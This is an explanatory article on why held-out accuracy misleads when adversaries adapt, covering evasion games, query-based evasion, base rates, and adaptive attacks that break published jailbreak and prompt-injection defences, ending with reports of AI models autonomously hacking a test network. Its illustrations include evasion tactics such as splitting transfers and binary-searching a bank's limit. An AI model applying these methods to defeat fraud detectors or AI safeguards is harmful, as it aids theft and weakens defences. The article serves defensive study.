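# Machine learning models in environments that respond to them: adapting adversaries, unstable ground truth and the limits of accuracy estimates

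## What held-out accuracy promises and what makes an environment non-benign

In machine learning, developers fit a computer program, the model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A bank, for example, can gather past payments that its investigators have marked as fraudulent or legitimate and have a learning algorithm search for a rule that tells them apart. Spam filters, malware detectors and many credit scores are built the same way. Organisations usually decide whether to deploy a model based on its held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions it makes on labelled data that the developers kept back from training.

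Held-out accuracy measures a model's performance on old data, but the organisation wants to know how it will perform on new data. Performance can differ for ordinary reasons, such as a hospital buying a different scanner or customers changing their spending in December. It can also differ because people respond to the model. Fraudsters change their methods once a bank starts blocking the old ones, loan applicants learn what a scoring system rewards, and a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Computer security researchers study such responses as adversarial machine learning, while economists and computer scientists write about strategic classification and performative prediction. Philosophers see a new case of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

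### Training and testing

Suppose the bank has 50,000 past payments. Each has an input (the amount, the time, the recipient, the age of the account) and a label, fraudulent or legitimate. The ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. The bank needs these payments both to choose a good model and to estimate how often that model will be right. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* why using the same payments for both purposes tends to make the estimate too high.

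A learning algorithm searches through a very large number of possible rules and picks one that fits the examples well. With so many rules, some will fit by accident because they match quirks of those particular payments. Developers call this overfitting. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep neural network, the type of model behind most recent progress in AI, will closely fit even random noise and then fail on new noise.

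So developers divide the data before training starts. The bank might give 40,000 payments to the algorithm and set aside the other 10,000 as a test set. Once the developers have settled on a model, they run it on the test set and count how many of its predictions match the labels. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The drawback is that the algorithm cannot learn from the payments in the test set. A variant, cross-validation, divides the data into several parts and uses each in turn as the test set.

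### What the test score guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, bounds how far a model's test score is likely to be from its true accuracy. It assumes that the test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. Here, the distribution consists of all possible payments and the probability of each.

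Fix a model, and call its true accuracy the share of correct predictions it would make over an endless supply of draws from that distribution. Each test case then works like a toss of one biased coin, which lands heads with a probability equal to the true accuracy. The average of many tosses stays close to that probability. This is how *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the bound, which for n test cases and any margin ε is:

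P( |test accuracy − true accuracy| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence, √(ln 40 / 2n). The margin is about 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 test cases, 4.3 with 1,000 and 13.6 with 100, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A bank concerned only that the model may be worse than its score can use the one-sided version in *A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning* (2025), which halves the bound on the probability of error and reduces the margin for 10,000 cases to 1.2 points.

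The bound is the same for any model, from a three-line rule to a neural network whose workings nobody understands, which helps explain why practitioners rely on it so heavily. But it does depend on the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that together suffice for inferring true accuracy from a test score: the test data are independent of the model, they are i.i.d., and there are enough of them.

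Anyone can check the sample size, but independence is harder to guarantee because developers tend to look at the score, adjust the model and test again. If they test 100 models that were all fixed in advance, adding up the 100 chances of error widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.0, which is tolerable. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) explains that this correction no longer applies if each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones, because the model has become a function of the test set. For that case, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) offers a worst-case argument that counts every sequence of scores the developers might have seen and every model they might have built in response. Putting that count into Hoeffding's inequality, for 100 rounds on 10,000 cases, gives a margin of about 21.5 points.

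Repeated testing on the same data has done less harm in practice than it could in the worst case. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which computer vision researchers had been testing models for years. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. Repeated testing doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the ranking of the models held and the drop was smaller for more recent models, whose developers had had the longest time to adapt to the old test set. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs came about. The two distributions differed even though the researchers were trying to sample the same one and nobody was working against them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*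 concludes more generally that a good test score supports an expectation of doing well on more data from the same source, but not on data from other sources.

### From the test set to the target environment

The target environment is the setting in which an organisation uses a model after testing, together with the data that setting produces. Spelda and Stritecky argue in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* (2021) that every deployment rests on two inferences. First, the model infers a general rule from the training data, and the test measures how often that rule is right on cases outside that data. Second, people infer that the target environment will resemble the test data. The measured accuracy carries over to the target environment only if this second inference is also sound. Developers can measure the model's accuracy to within a percentage point or two, but they normally don't measure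 how reliable the human inference is.

The bank's inference that future payments will resemble the test set can rest on very few cases. Spelda and Stritecky give both inferences the same form: a certain share of the observed cases turned out a certain way, so about that share of all cases will. For the model, the cases are 10,000 payments. For the bank, they are earlier deployments after which it could check whether the payments resembled the test set. With eight such deployments, the margin would be 48 percentage points if Hoeffding's inequality applied. It would apply only if those eight deployments and the next one were i.i.d. draws from a fixed distribution of deployments, which is more or less what the bank was trying to establish.

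Spelda and Stritecky therefore regard a statistical justification of the human inference as circular, and trace the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can justify induction without relying on induction. They instead propose following whichever methods have the best record so far, without promising that those methods will be reliable.

Developers can loosen the i.i.d. assumption by training on data from several environments. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. The target environment may then differ from any one of the training environments, but developers still have to assume that the patterns will hold there and that it will differ from the training environments no more than they differ from each other.

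More testing on the same data doesn't help much either. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, warns that cross-validation assumes i.i.d. data and cannot detect when the assumption is false. Shuffling and re-splitting one pool of payments only compares the pool with itself. One of Keevers's examples is Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated influenza activity from web searches. It predicted outbreaks accurately for several years, then suddenly got their timing and intensity wrong.

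*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures the gap for a current security tool, the classifier that flags malicious prompts, which are texts written to make a language model misbehave. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On held-out data, one representative classifier reached 0.997. When the researchers left out one whole source of data at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing source, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. This drop occurred because the test prompts came from a different collection, without anyone studying the classifier and rewriting prompts to get past it.

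### Non-benign environments

For a long time, most machine learning research assumed a benign environment, in which the inputs a model receives in use share the statistical properties of its training inputs. This assumption helped researchers design algorithms, but it excluded people who choose an input because the model will get it wrong.

Spelda and Stritecky call a target environment non-benign when it contains adversaries who try to make the deployed model less reliable by generating data "aimed to maximise distribution shifts". A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the target environment. The adversaries may be bounded, with limits on what they can do, or unbounded.

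The attacks differ in which match between datasets the adversary tries to break. Poisoning, which means tampering with the data or labels used to train or test a model, targets the match between training data and test data. Its effects range from the model learning a few errors that help the attacker to the model failing to learn at all. In the worst case that Spelda and Stritecky consider, the labels are no longer related to the inputs. David Wolpert's "No Free Lunch" theorem then applies, and nobody has reason in advance to expect one model to be more accurate than another.

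A less dramatic poisoning attack may be harder to notice. For example, a fraud ring could send hundreds of small transfers between its own accounts and never dispute them, so that the bank's records mark the pattern as legitimate. If the transfers enter the records before the bank splits them into training and test data, they contaminate both sets alike. The two sets still match each other, so the held-out accuracy looks as good as before.

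Evasion undermines the match between test data and the target environment. The attacker changes an input so that the deployed model misclassifies it, without interfering with training. Spelda and Stritecky attribute this vulnerability to the way training works. A learning algorithm keeps any pattern that helps it predict the labels, including patterns that mean nothing to a person and may hold only in the data at hand. Attackers can manipulate such patterns. For example, tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph can cause an image classifier to mislabel it. A fraud model may have more ordinary weaknesses. If past thieves mostly moved large sums at night, a thief who moves small sums at noon has a fair chance of avoiding detection.

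Spelda and Stritecky describe the ground truth in non-benign environments as unstable, although successful evasion usually doesn't change the true label of a payment. A thief's small transfer at noon is still theft. Evasion instead changes the relation between inputs and labels across the whole stream of payments. Small daytime transfers used to be a good sign of honesty, but they became a weaker one once thieves learned this.

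How much a test score is worth under attack depends on what the defender assumes about the attackers. Security researchers set out these assumptions in a threat model, which describes what attackers want, know and can do. At one extreme, the defender assumes there are no attackers and relies on the test score as it stands. At the other, the defender expects an unknown number of unbounded adversaries, and so must expect the target data to have nothing in common with the test data. Real banks fall somewhere in between, depending on what they know about criminals. Spelda and Stritecky warn that this knowledge may be ill-informed or lean too far towards either extreme.

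Even the ranking of models, which held up in the ImageNet result when the scores did not, may not hold up here. A fraudster works against whichever model the bank is using, usually the one that did best in testing, whereas nobody chose the new ImageNet photographs to make the leading model fail.

### Drift, hostility, self-interest and the effects of prediction

Hostile agents are only one reason a target environment differs from the test data, and what an operator should expect next depends on the reason.

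Ordinary drift would happen whether or not the model existed. Grote and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 virus, which mutated until many of the early symptoms were no longer useful for predicting infection. This is concept drift, a distribution shift in which the relation between inputs and correct labels changes over time. The mutations were not a response to diagnostic models. For the bank, drift might come from a new payment app or a rise in online shopping. Drift can do a great deal of damage, but it does not tend to move toward the cases that the model gets wrong.

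Hostile adaptation tends to make a model's rare mistakes common. A thief who finds a type of payment that a fraud-detection model misjudges will use it again and may sell the method to others. A mistake that accounted for one test case in a thousand can then account for most of the next month's fraud. The test score correctly measured how rare the mistake was among old payments, but not how often people would provoke it once they could profit from it.

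Many people change their behaviour because of a model without wanting it to fail. For example, a customer whose rent payment the bank once blocked may now split the rent into two smaller transfers. The customer is honest and the model is right to let both transfers through, but they no longer look like the payments in the test set, and such transfers will gradually accumulate in the bank's records. People acting in their own interest can also change the facts the model is supposed to predict. A borrower who pays off a credit card to raise a credit score may actually have become more likely to repay the next loan.

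Sometimes a prediction affects outcomes because an organisation acts on it, even if nobody adapts to the model. If a bank freezes every account that its model flags, those accounts send no payments next month. Grote and colleagues mention epidemiological models that inform decisions about when to end a lockdown. Those decisions then influence the epidemic that the models forecast. Performative prediction is the general name for prediction in which deploying the model changes the distribution it predicts. Strictly, the definition also covers the thief and the customer who divides the rent, since both act as they do because the bank has deployed a model.

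A responding environment is any target environment whose data change because the model is in use, with or without hostile intent. The term does not cover drift. A bank whose missed fraud rises over a few months may be seeing several of these causes at once, and the totals alone will not show how much each contributed.

### Base rates and the payment example

Held-out accuracy has another weakness, even when the target environment matches the test data perfectly. Suppose the bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a month and 2,000 of them are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases that are positive (here, fraudulent), is 0.2%. The bank's model has a recall of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of the fraudulent payments, and it raises a false alarm on 1% of the legitimate ones.

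| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model correctly classifies 1,800 fraudulent and 988,020 legitimate payments, so its accuracy is 98.98%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, is 1,800 out of 11,780, or 15.3%. For every fraud it catches, the bank's staff also investigate five or six legitimate payments. A model that never flags anything correctly classifies all 998,000 legitimate payments and misses every fraud, yet its accuracy is higher, at 99.8%. Practitioners often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, partly to avoid this problem. The first model has an F1 score of 0.26, and the one that never flags anything has a score of zero.

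People regularly misjudge such figures because they overlook the base rate. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces the error with a medical test that is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake vastly outnumber the sick. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the general relation:

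precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

When the base rate is tiny, the false alarm term makes up most of the denominator of precision. Raising the payment model's recall from 90% to 100% would lift its precision only from 15.3% to 16.7%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of legitimate payments would lift it from 15.3% to 64.3%.

Axelsson applied this reasoning to systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. His example was a small installation producing 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffering two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be genuine. With a more realistic recall of 70% and the same false alarm rate, 58% would be genuine. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would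 be. He concluded that false alarms limit what an intrusion detector can do more than missed attacks do.

Axelsson expected a security officer who keeps meeting false alarms to stop taking any of them seriously, but he had no experiments on intrusion detection and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. The tolerable share of false alarms will vary. A bank that can settle an alert by texting the customer may accept a precision of 15.3%, but one that has to pay an investigator for each alert may not.

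Base rates also complicate testing. At 0.2%, a random test set of 10,000 payments contains about 20 frauds. The 1.4-point margin applies to accuracy over all 10,000 cases, but recall is estimated from only those 20, and Hoeffding's inequality gives that estimate a margin of about 30 points. Developers can narrow it by building a test set with more fraud. In a set that is half fraudulent, the same model, with recall and false alarm rate unchanged, has an accuracy of 94.5% and a precision of 98.9%. That precision would badly mislead a bank whose real base rate is 0.2%. The real base rate also changes. If fraud fell by half and nothing else changed, precision would drop from 15.3% to 8.3%, even though the model would still distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones equally well.

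Accuracy barely changes in the outcome the bank fears most. If every thief finds a way past the model, recall falls from 90% to zero and all 2,000 fraudulent payments go through, but accuracy falls only from 98.98% to 98.80%. A tester with a random sample of 10,000 payments could not distinguish that drop from chance variation.

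## Adversaries who adapt their inputs to the model

Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to pad their emails with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When developers adjusted the filters to catch these tricks, spammers invented new ones. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, an approach that a 2018 paper of the same title calls pioneering. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that methods for coping with concept drift do not solve the problem. Those methods allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

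### Evasion as a game

The defender moves first by training a classifier C, which labels each case as malicious (+) or innocent (−). A case x is a list of features, such as the words in an email or the amount and time of a payment. The attacker then chooses a rule A that replaces each malicious case x with an altered version, A(x). Innocent people don't adapt to the classifier, so their cases stay the same.

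Altering a case costs the attacker something. Dalvi and colleagues write W(x, x′) for the cost of turning x into x′, which is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. Let u(C(A(x)), y) be the attacker's gain when the classifier labels the altered case and its true class is y. The attacker chooses A to maximise

Σ P(x, y) · [ u(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

where P(x, y) is the probability of each case and the sum runs over all of them. The defender maximises a similar sum, with the defender's own gains and losses, minus the cost of measuring the features. It follows that a rational attacker alters a case only if the classifier would otherwise catch it and the cheapest successful disguise costs less than getting through is worth.

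Dalvi and colleagues solved the attacker's problem for naive Bayes, which was then the standard classifier for spam. Naive Bayes scores each feature by how much more common it is in malicious cases than in innocent ones, adds up the scores, and flags the case if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the bank's model works this way and flags any payment that scores above 4. A thief plans a transfer that would score 6.5: 3 points for the large amount, 2 for a recipient the customer has never paid and 1.5 for the late hour. To avoid the flag, the thief has to lower the score by at least 2.5 points.

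| Possible change | Points removed | Cost to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Split the transfer into several small ones | 3 | $60 |
| Use a recipient the customer has paid before | 2 | $200 |
| Send the money at noon | 1.5 | $10 |

The cheapest disguise is to split the transfer, which costs $60. A thief will pay that if he expects to steal $500, but not if he expects to steal $50. *Adversarial classification* also uses the example of fraudsters who replace one huge transaction with smaller, more frequent ones.

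The bank could make evasion more expensive by lowering the threshold to 1.5. The thief would then have to remove 5 points by both splitting the transfer and using an established recipient, which would cost $260 in total. But the bank would also flag every honest payment to a new recipient, because that feature alone scores 2 points.

A thief with three possible changes can compare the combinations by hand. A spammer can choose from thousands of words, which makes finding the exact cheapest combination computationally hard. Dalvi and colleagues avoided having to solve the exact problem by rounding the scores. In two of their three experimental set-ups, their program took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

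Disguising an attack can also make it less useful. An advertisement that no longer mentions the product will pass the filter but won't sell the product. Dritsoula (2017) includes this effect in a later game, in which the attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against the loss from being caught.

The defender's answer is to work out where disguised cases will end up. For each innocent-looking case x′, the defender adds up the probabilities of all the malicious cases that the attacker would turn into x′:

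P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

If many spam emails would turn into x′ after the cheapest disguise, x′ becomes suspicious even though it looks harmless.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to an email in one set-up and replace up to 20 words with synonyms in another. The table gives the results when a blocked legitimate email counted as ten times as bad as a missed spam email. The accuracy figures are calculated from the two columns of errors.

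| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Legitimate email blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 | 96.7% |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 | 83.3% |
| Adversary-aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 | 96.8% |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 | 85.8% |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 | 94.3% |

With 20 extra words, all of the spam got through the ordinary filter. Its accuracy was 83.3%, almost exactly that of a filter that blocks nothing.

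The researchers also imitated ordinary drift by training the filters on the linguistics list and testing them on a different collection of email. The results were only marginally worse than when they trained and tested on the second collection, so the filters could handle a change of subject matter even though they failed completely against someone who knew their scores.

The adversary-aware filter recovered because Dalvi and colleagues gave it a lot of information. Both players knew each other's costs and gains, the attacker knew the original filter in full, and the attacker did not expect the defender to respond. The training data were also free of tampering (a later section covers poisoned labels).

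Even with all this information, the game did not settle when the researchers let it continue, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Spammers added words that the filter rated as innocent, which made those words common in spam and therefore suspicious. When the spammers dropped them, the words became innocent again, and the spammers went back to using them.

Game theorists would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if each alteration either lowers the adversary's payoff by one unit or is impossible. Computing it requires the exact probability of every case, which neither side has in practice.

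### Finding a cheap evasion by trial and error

Real attackers rarely know the defender's model in full. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much they could learn by experimenting. In their version of the game, the attacker submits cases of their own choosing and sees only whether the classifier flags them. The attacker starts with one case that the classifier flags and one that it lets through, and wants the cheapest case that gets through. Lowd and Meek call its cost the minimal adversarial cost:

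MAC(c, a) = min a(x), over all x that the classifier c does not flag

where a(x) is the cost to the attacker of using x. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the whole classifier, only to find a case whose cost is close to this minimum. The number of submissions, or queries, then becomes a measure of how hard the classifier is to evade.

Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which, like naive Bayes, add up weighted features. If the features are quantities such as amounts of money, the attacker can estimate each weight with a binary search, halving the range of possible values with each query. The lowest-cost evasion then changes only one feature, the one that lowers the score most per unit of cost.

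With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, finding out which ones matter can be computationally intractable. Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can evade the filter without knowing this. The attacker starts from an email that passes and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, for as long as the email still passes. If all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, the final email has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

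Lowd and Meek tried this attack on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median successful run took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries and changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list of words available to the attacker. More than half of the successful runs changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the worst changed 50% more. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the attacker never found a usable starting point. They thought a real spammer could usually fix this by starting from a different pair of emails.

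Knowing which English words are most common greatly reduced the number of queries an attacker needed against the naive Bayes filter. The median fell from 261,000 queries with a dictionary of 23,000 words to 25,000 with only the 1,000 most common words, although the attacker then had to change 34 words instead of 23 to disguise the input.

Whether 25,000 queries is a serious obstacle depends on what the attacker must spend or risk on each one. A spammer can send test emails to their own account for almost nothing, but a thief who tests a bank's model has to send real payments from accounts that the bank may freeze.

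### Average error and chosen error

Suppose thieves learn enough about the model in the payment example to reduce its recall from 90% to 40%. Missed fraud rises from 200 cases a month to 1,200, but accuracy falls only from 98.98% to 98.88%.

The deeper problem is that held-out accuracy weights each mistake by how often it came up in the old data, whereas attackers seek mistakes out. If L is the loss from an error, f the model and (x, y) a case with its correct label, the ordinary test estimates the average loss:

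E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, contrast this with the loss when an attacker may replace x with the most damaging x′ within reach:

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum is over every x′ the attacker is able to use

Developers can estimate the first quantity from a few hundred or a few thousand random cases. To find the second, they have to search for the most damaging x′ in each case, and they can rarely be sure they have found it. Random testing helps very little with this search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone looking for it may find it much sooner.

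Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose each disguised payment has a 0.1% chance of passing and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. A model that stops 99.9% of attempts will therefore probably let in anyone who can afford to make a few thousand.

This calculation assumes that the thief learns nothing from failure. A thief who remembers which disguises have failed won't repeat them, and one who understands why they failed can do much better. Suppose the bank blocks all payments above a secret limit somewhere between $0 and $10,000, and the thief wants to know the limit to the nearest $10. Trying the possible amounts one by one could take 1,000 payments. Starting at $5,000 and halving the remaining range each time takes only ten. Once the thief knows the limit, every payment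 below it passes, so the original 0.1% can't be used to estimate how often the thief will succeed from then on.

An attacker's failed attempts can also help the defender. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to machine learning systems with millions of users and tried to break them. They found that attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt, even when they know every detail of the model. A system that cuts off people who submit several bad inputs therefore makes it harder to find an input that works. This protection comes from controls around the model, so the model's accuracy doesn't reflect it.

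### Why old attacks overstate robustness

A developer might test a model's resistance to attackers by collecting known attacks and counting how many succeed. This is a static evaluation, since the attacks stay the same whatever the defence. It gives only a lower limit on the model's vulnerability, because attacks outside the collection may do much more damage than any in it.

The gap tends to be wide because the old attacks were designed before the new defence existed. They are in the collection because they worked on earlier systems, and the developers of the new defence have usually seen them and may have trained on them. An adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and revises the attack after each failure.

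In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny pixel changes could make a neural network misclassify an image. Other researchers then proposed defences and measured them by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image by up to a small fixed amount. Many defences scored well until someone designed an attack specifically against them. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner showed how to bypass ten methods of detecting altered images.

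Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Some defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, so the standard attacks failed and the defences appeared to work. They gave "a false sense of security", in the words of the title of a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, because the images that could fool the model were still there. Carlini and colleagues explain that attackers could recover a usable gradient by querying the model or by measuring the error in a different way, as demonstrated in the 2018 paper.

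Carlini and colleagues responded in 2019 with advice on how to test a defence. Developers should state their threat model and assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if they can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. They should then try as hard as they can to break their own defence, because a claim of robustness is a claim that no attack within the threat model will succeed. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks of "very limited utility".

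Even after this advice, attackers who knew the defence defeated models with high robust accuracy. Evtimov and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues as one example, and attribute such failures to the benchmark itself, which fixes what the attacker can do.

Adversarial training has lasted better than other defenses. In this method, developers generate new attacks against the model while it is learning and train it to resist them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, say this gives image classifiers meaningful robustness, but only to the kinds of attack developers use in training.

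Replaying old attacks is still useful because a defence that fails against them is certainly weak, and because it shows whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. OpenAI's safety overview for its language model GPT-6 Astra describes using regression tests to check the model against attacks from earlier testing periods, alongside new internal and external testing.

### The same gap in language-model defences

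Developers of language models defend against two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for another person. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers who moved from images to language models largely forgot the earlier lesson. Many tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against generic automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

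Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, while others train the model on examples of attacks, use a separate filter, or rely on information that the attacker is not supposed to know. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero, but the adapted attacks raised it above 90% for most of them. The rate for one defence rose from 2% on a static benchmark to 96%, and one of the more resistant filters still let through 71% of attacks.

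The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 participants together found successful attacks in every scenario. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of these scenarios, so a defence that withstands automated testing may still fail against people.

These figures don't measure the effort each attack took. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also tested different defences with different procedures, so the rates can't be used to rank the 12. Some of the increase may come from the number of tries alone. An attacker who learned nothing between tries and had an independent 1% chance of success on each would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

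In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. For each of seven defences against prompt injection, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. On a second small model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

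The two rates come from different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose from cases where the model was vulnerable. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore be due to the adaptive attacks having easier cases. The sample of 40 is also so small that, even if it had been drawn at random, the rate for any one defence would have a margin of error of about 21 points by Hoeffding's inequality.

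He and colleagues attribute the gap to defences that check whether a text resembles a known attack, which an attacker can evade by rewording the text. They instead train the model to check whether each action serves the user's task, using attacks from a simulated attacker rewarded for variety. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded less than 4% of the time on average against this defence. That is a much better result than a low success rate for old attacks, but the researchers chose the six attacks themselves. Several of the 12 defences in the earlier study had also looked strong until other people tried to break them.

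### What real attackers do

Practitioners often reply that criminals don't work like researchers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the most detailed case for this view. It reviews 88 papers on attacks and defences published at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems.

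For evidence about actual attackers, Apruzzese and colleagues turned to a company that sells a detector for phishing pages, which are websites that imitate a trusted brand to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. The researchers looked through about half of these until they had 100 that might have been deliberate evasions. They found no sign that the phishers had calculated gradients. The phishers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a logo, writing the company's name in a different style or leaving the name out.

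Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain, because an educated guess and a calculated change may look alike. Their sample also contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it excludes any phishing page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless. The study is good evidence that simple evasion is common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare.

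The lack of public reports is similarly hard to interpret. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Companies may have had few such attacks, or they may not have noticed or reported them.

Attackers have good economic reasons to use simple methods, though. The head of AI at the security company Sophos argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Criminals have little reason to pay for such a tool when plenty of cruder attacks already get past detectors. Attackers can also bypass the model by moving to a channel it doesn't monitor, which the next section covers.

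Attackers of real systems often can't get the unambiguous answers that Lowd and Meek assumed. Facebook's defence against spam has several layers, and the first is designed to stop automated activity, including rapid repeated queries. A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer did it, and may see different responses to the same post.

Query counts can also mislead in the other direction. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which participants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

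| Final rank | Queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 343 |
| 3 | 608 |
| 4 | 9,982 |

The winners needed the fewest queries because they knew a lot about how web pages work. But it took two people until the last of the contest's 42 days to finish, while the third-place contestant, working alone, took 12 days. The fourth team automated its queries and probably put in little human effort. A bank that limits each customer to 1,000 queries would stop the fourth team but not the first three. The contest was still easier than attacking a bank, because the detectors returned an exact probability and contestants could try as often as they liked without risking arrest.

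Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a 90% success rate in a laboratory doesn't predict that 90% of real attacks will succeed. Most criminals have less time, information and computing power than the researchers, and many will choose an easier target. Someone who wants to predict next year's fraud losses needs to know how much attackers spend on an attack and earn from it, as in the game that Dalvi and colleagues described.

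But this doesn't make held-out accuracy more reliable under attack. The phishers who blurred their logos adapted to a detector, as does a thief who splits up a transfer after the bank blocks a large one, and neither needs to understand gradients. Evtimov and colleagues likewise concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. The dispute is mostly about which attacks defenders should prepare for first.

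### How assumptions about skill become outdated

Defenders who rely on attackers lacking skill or patience have to keep checking that this is still true. AI systems can now do some of the work that used to require an expert. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built, without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

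According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers worked from a threat model and put the design through a security review. They did not deliberately plant a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

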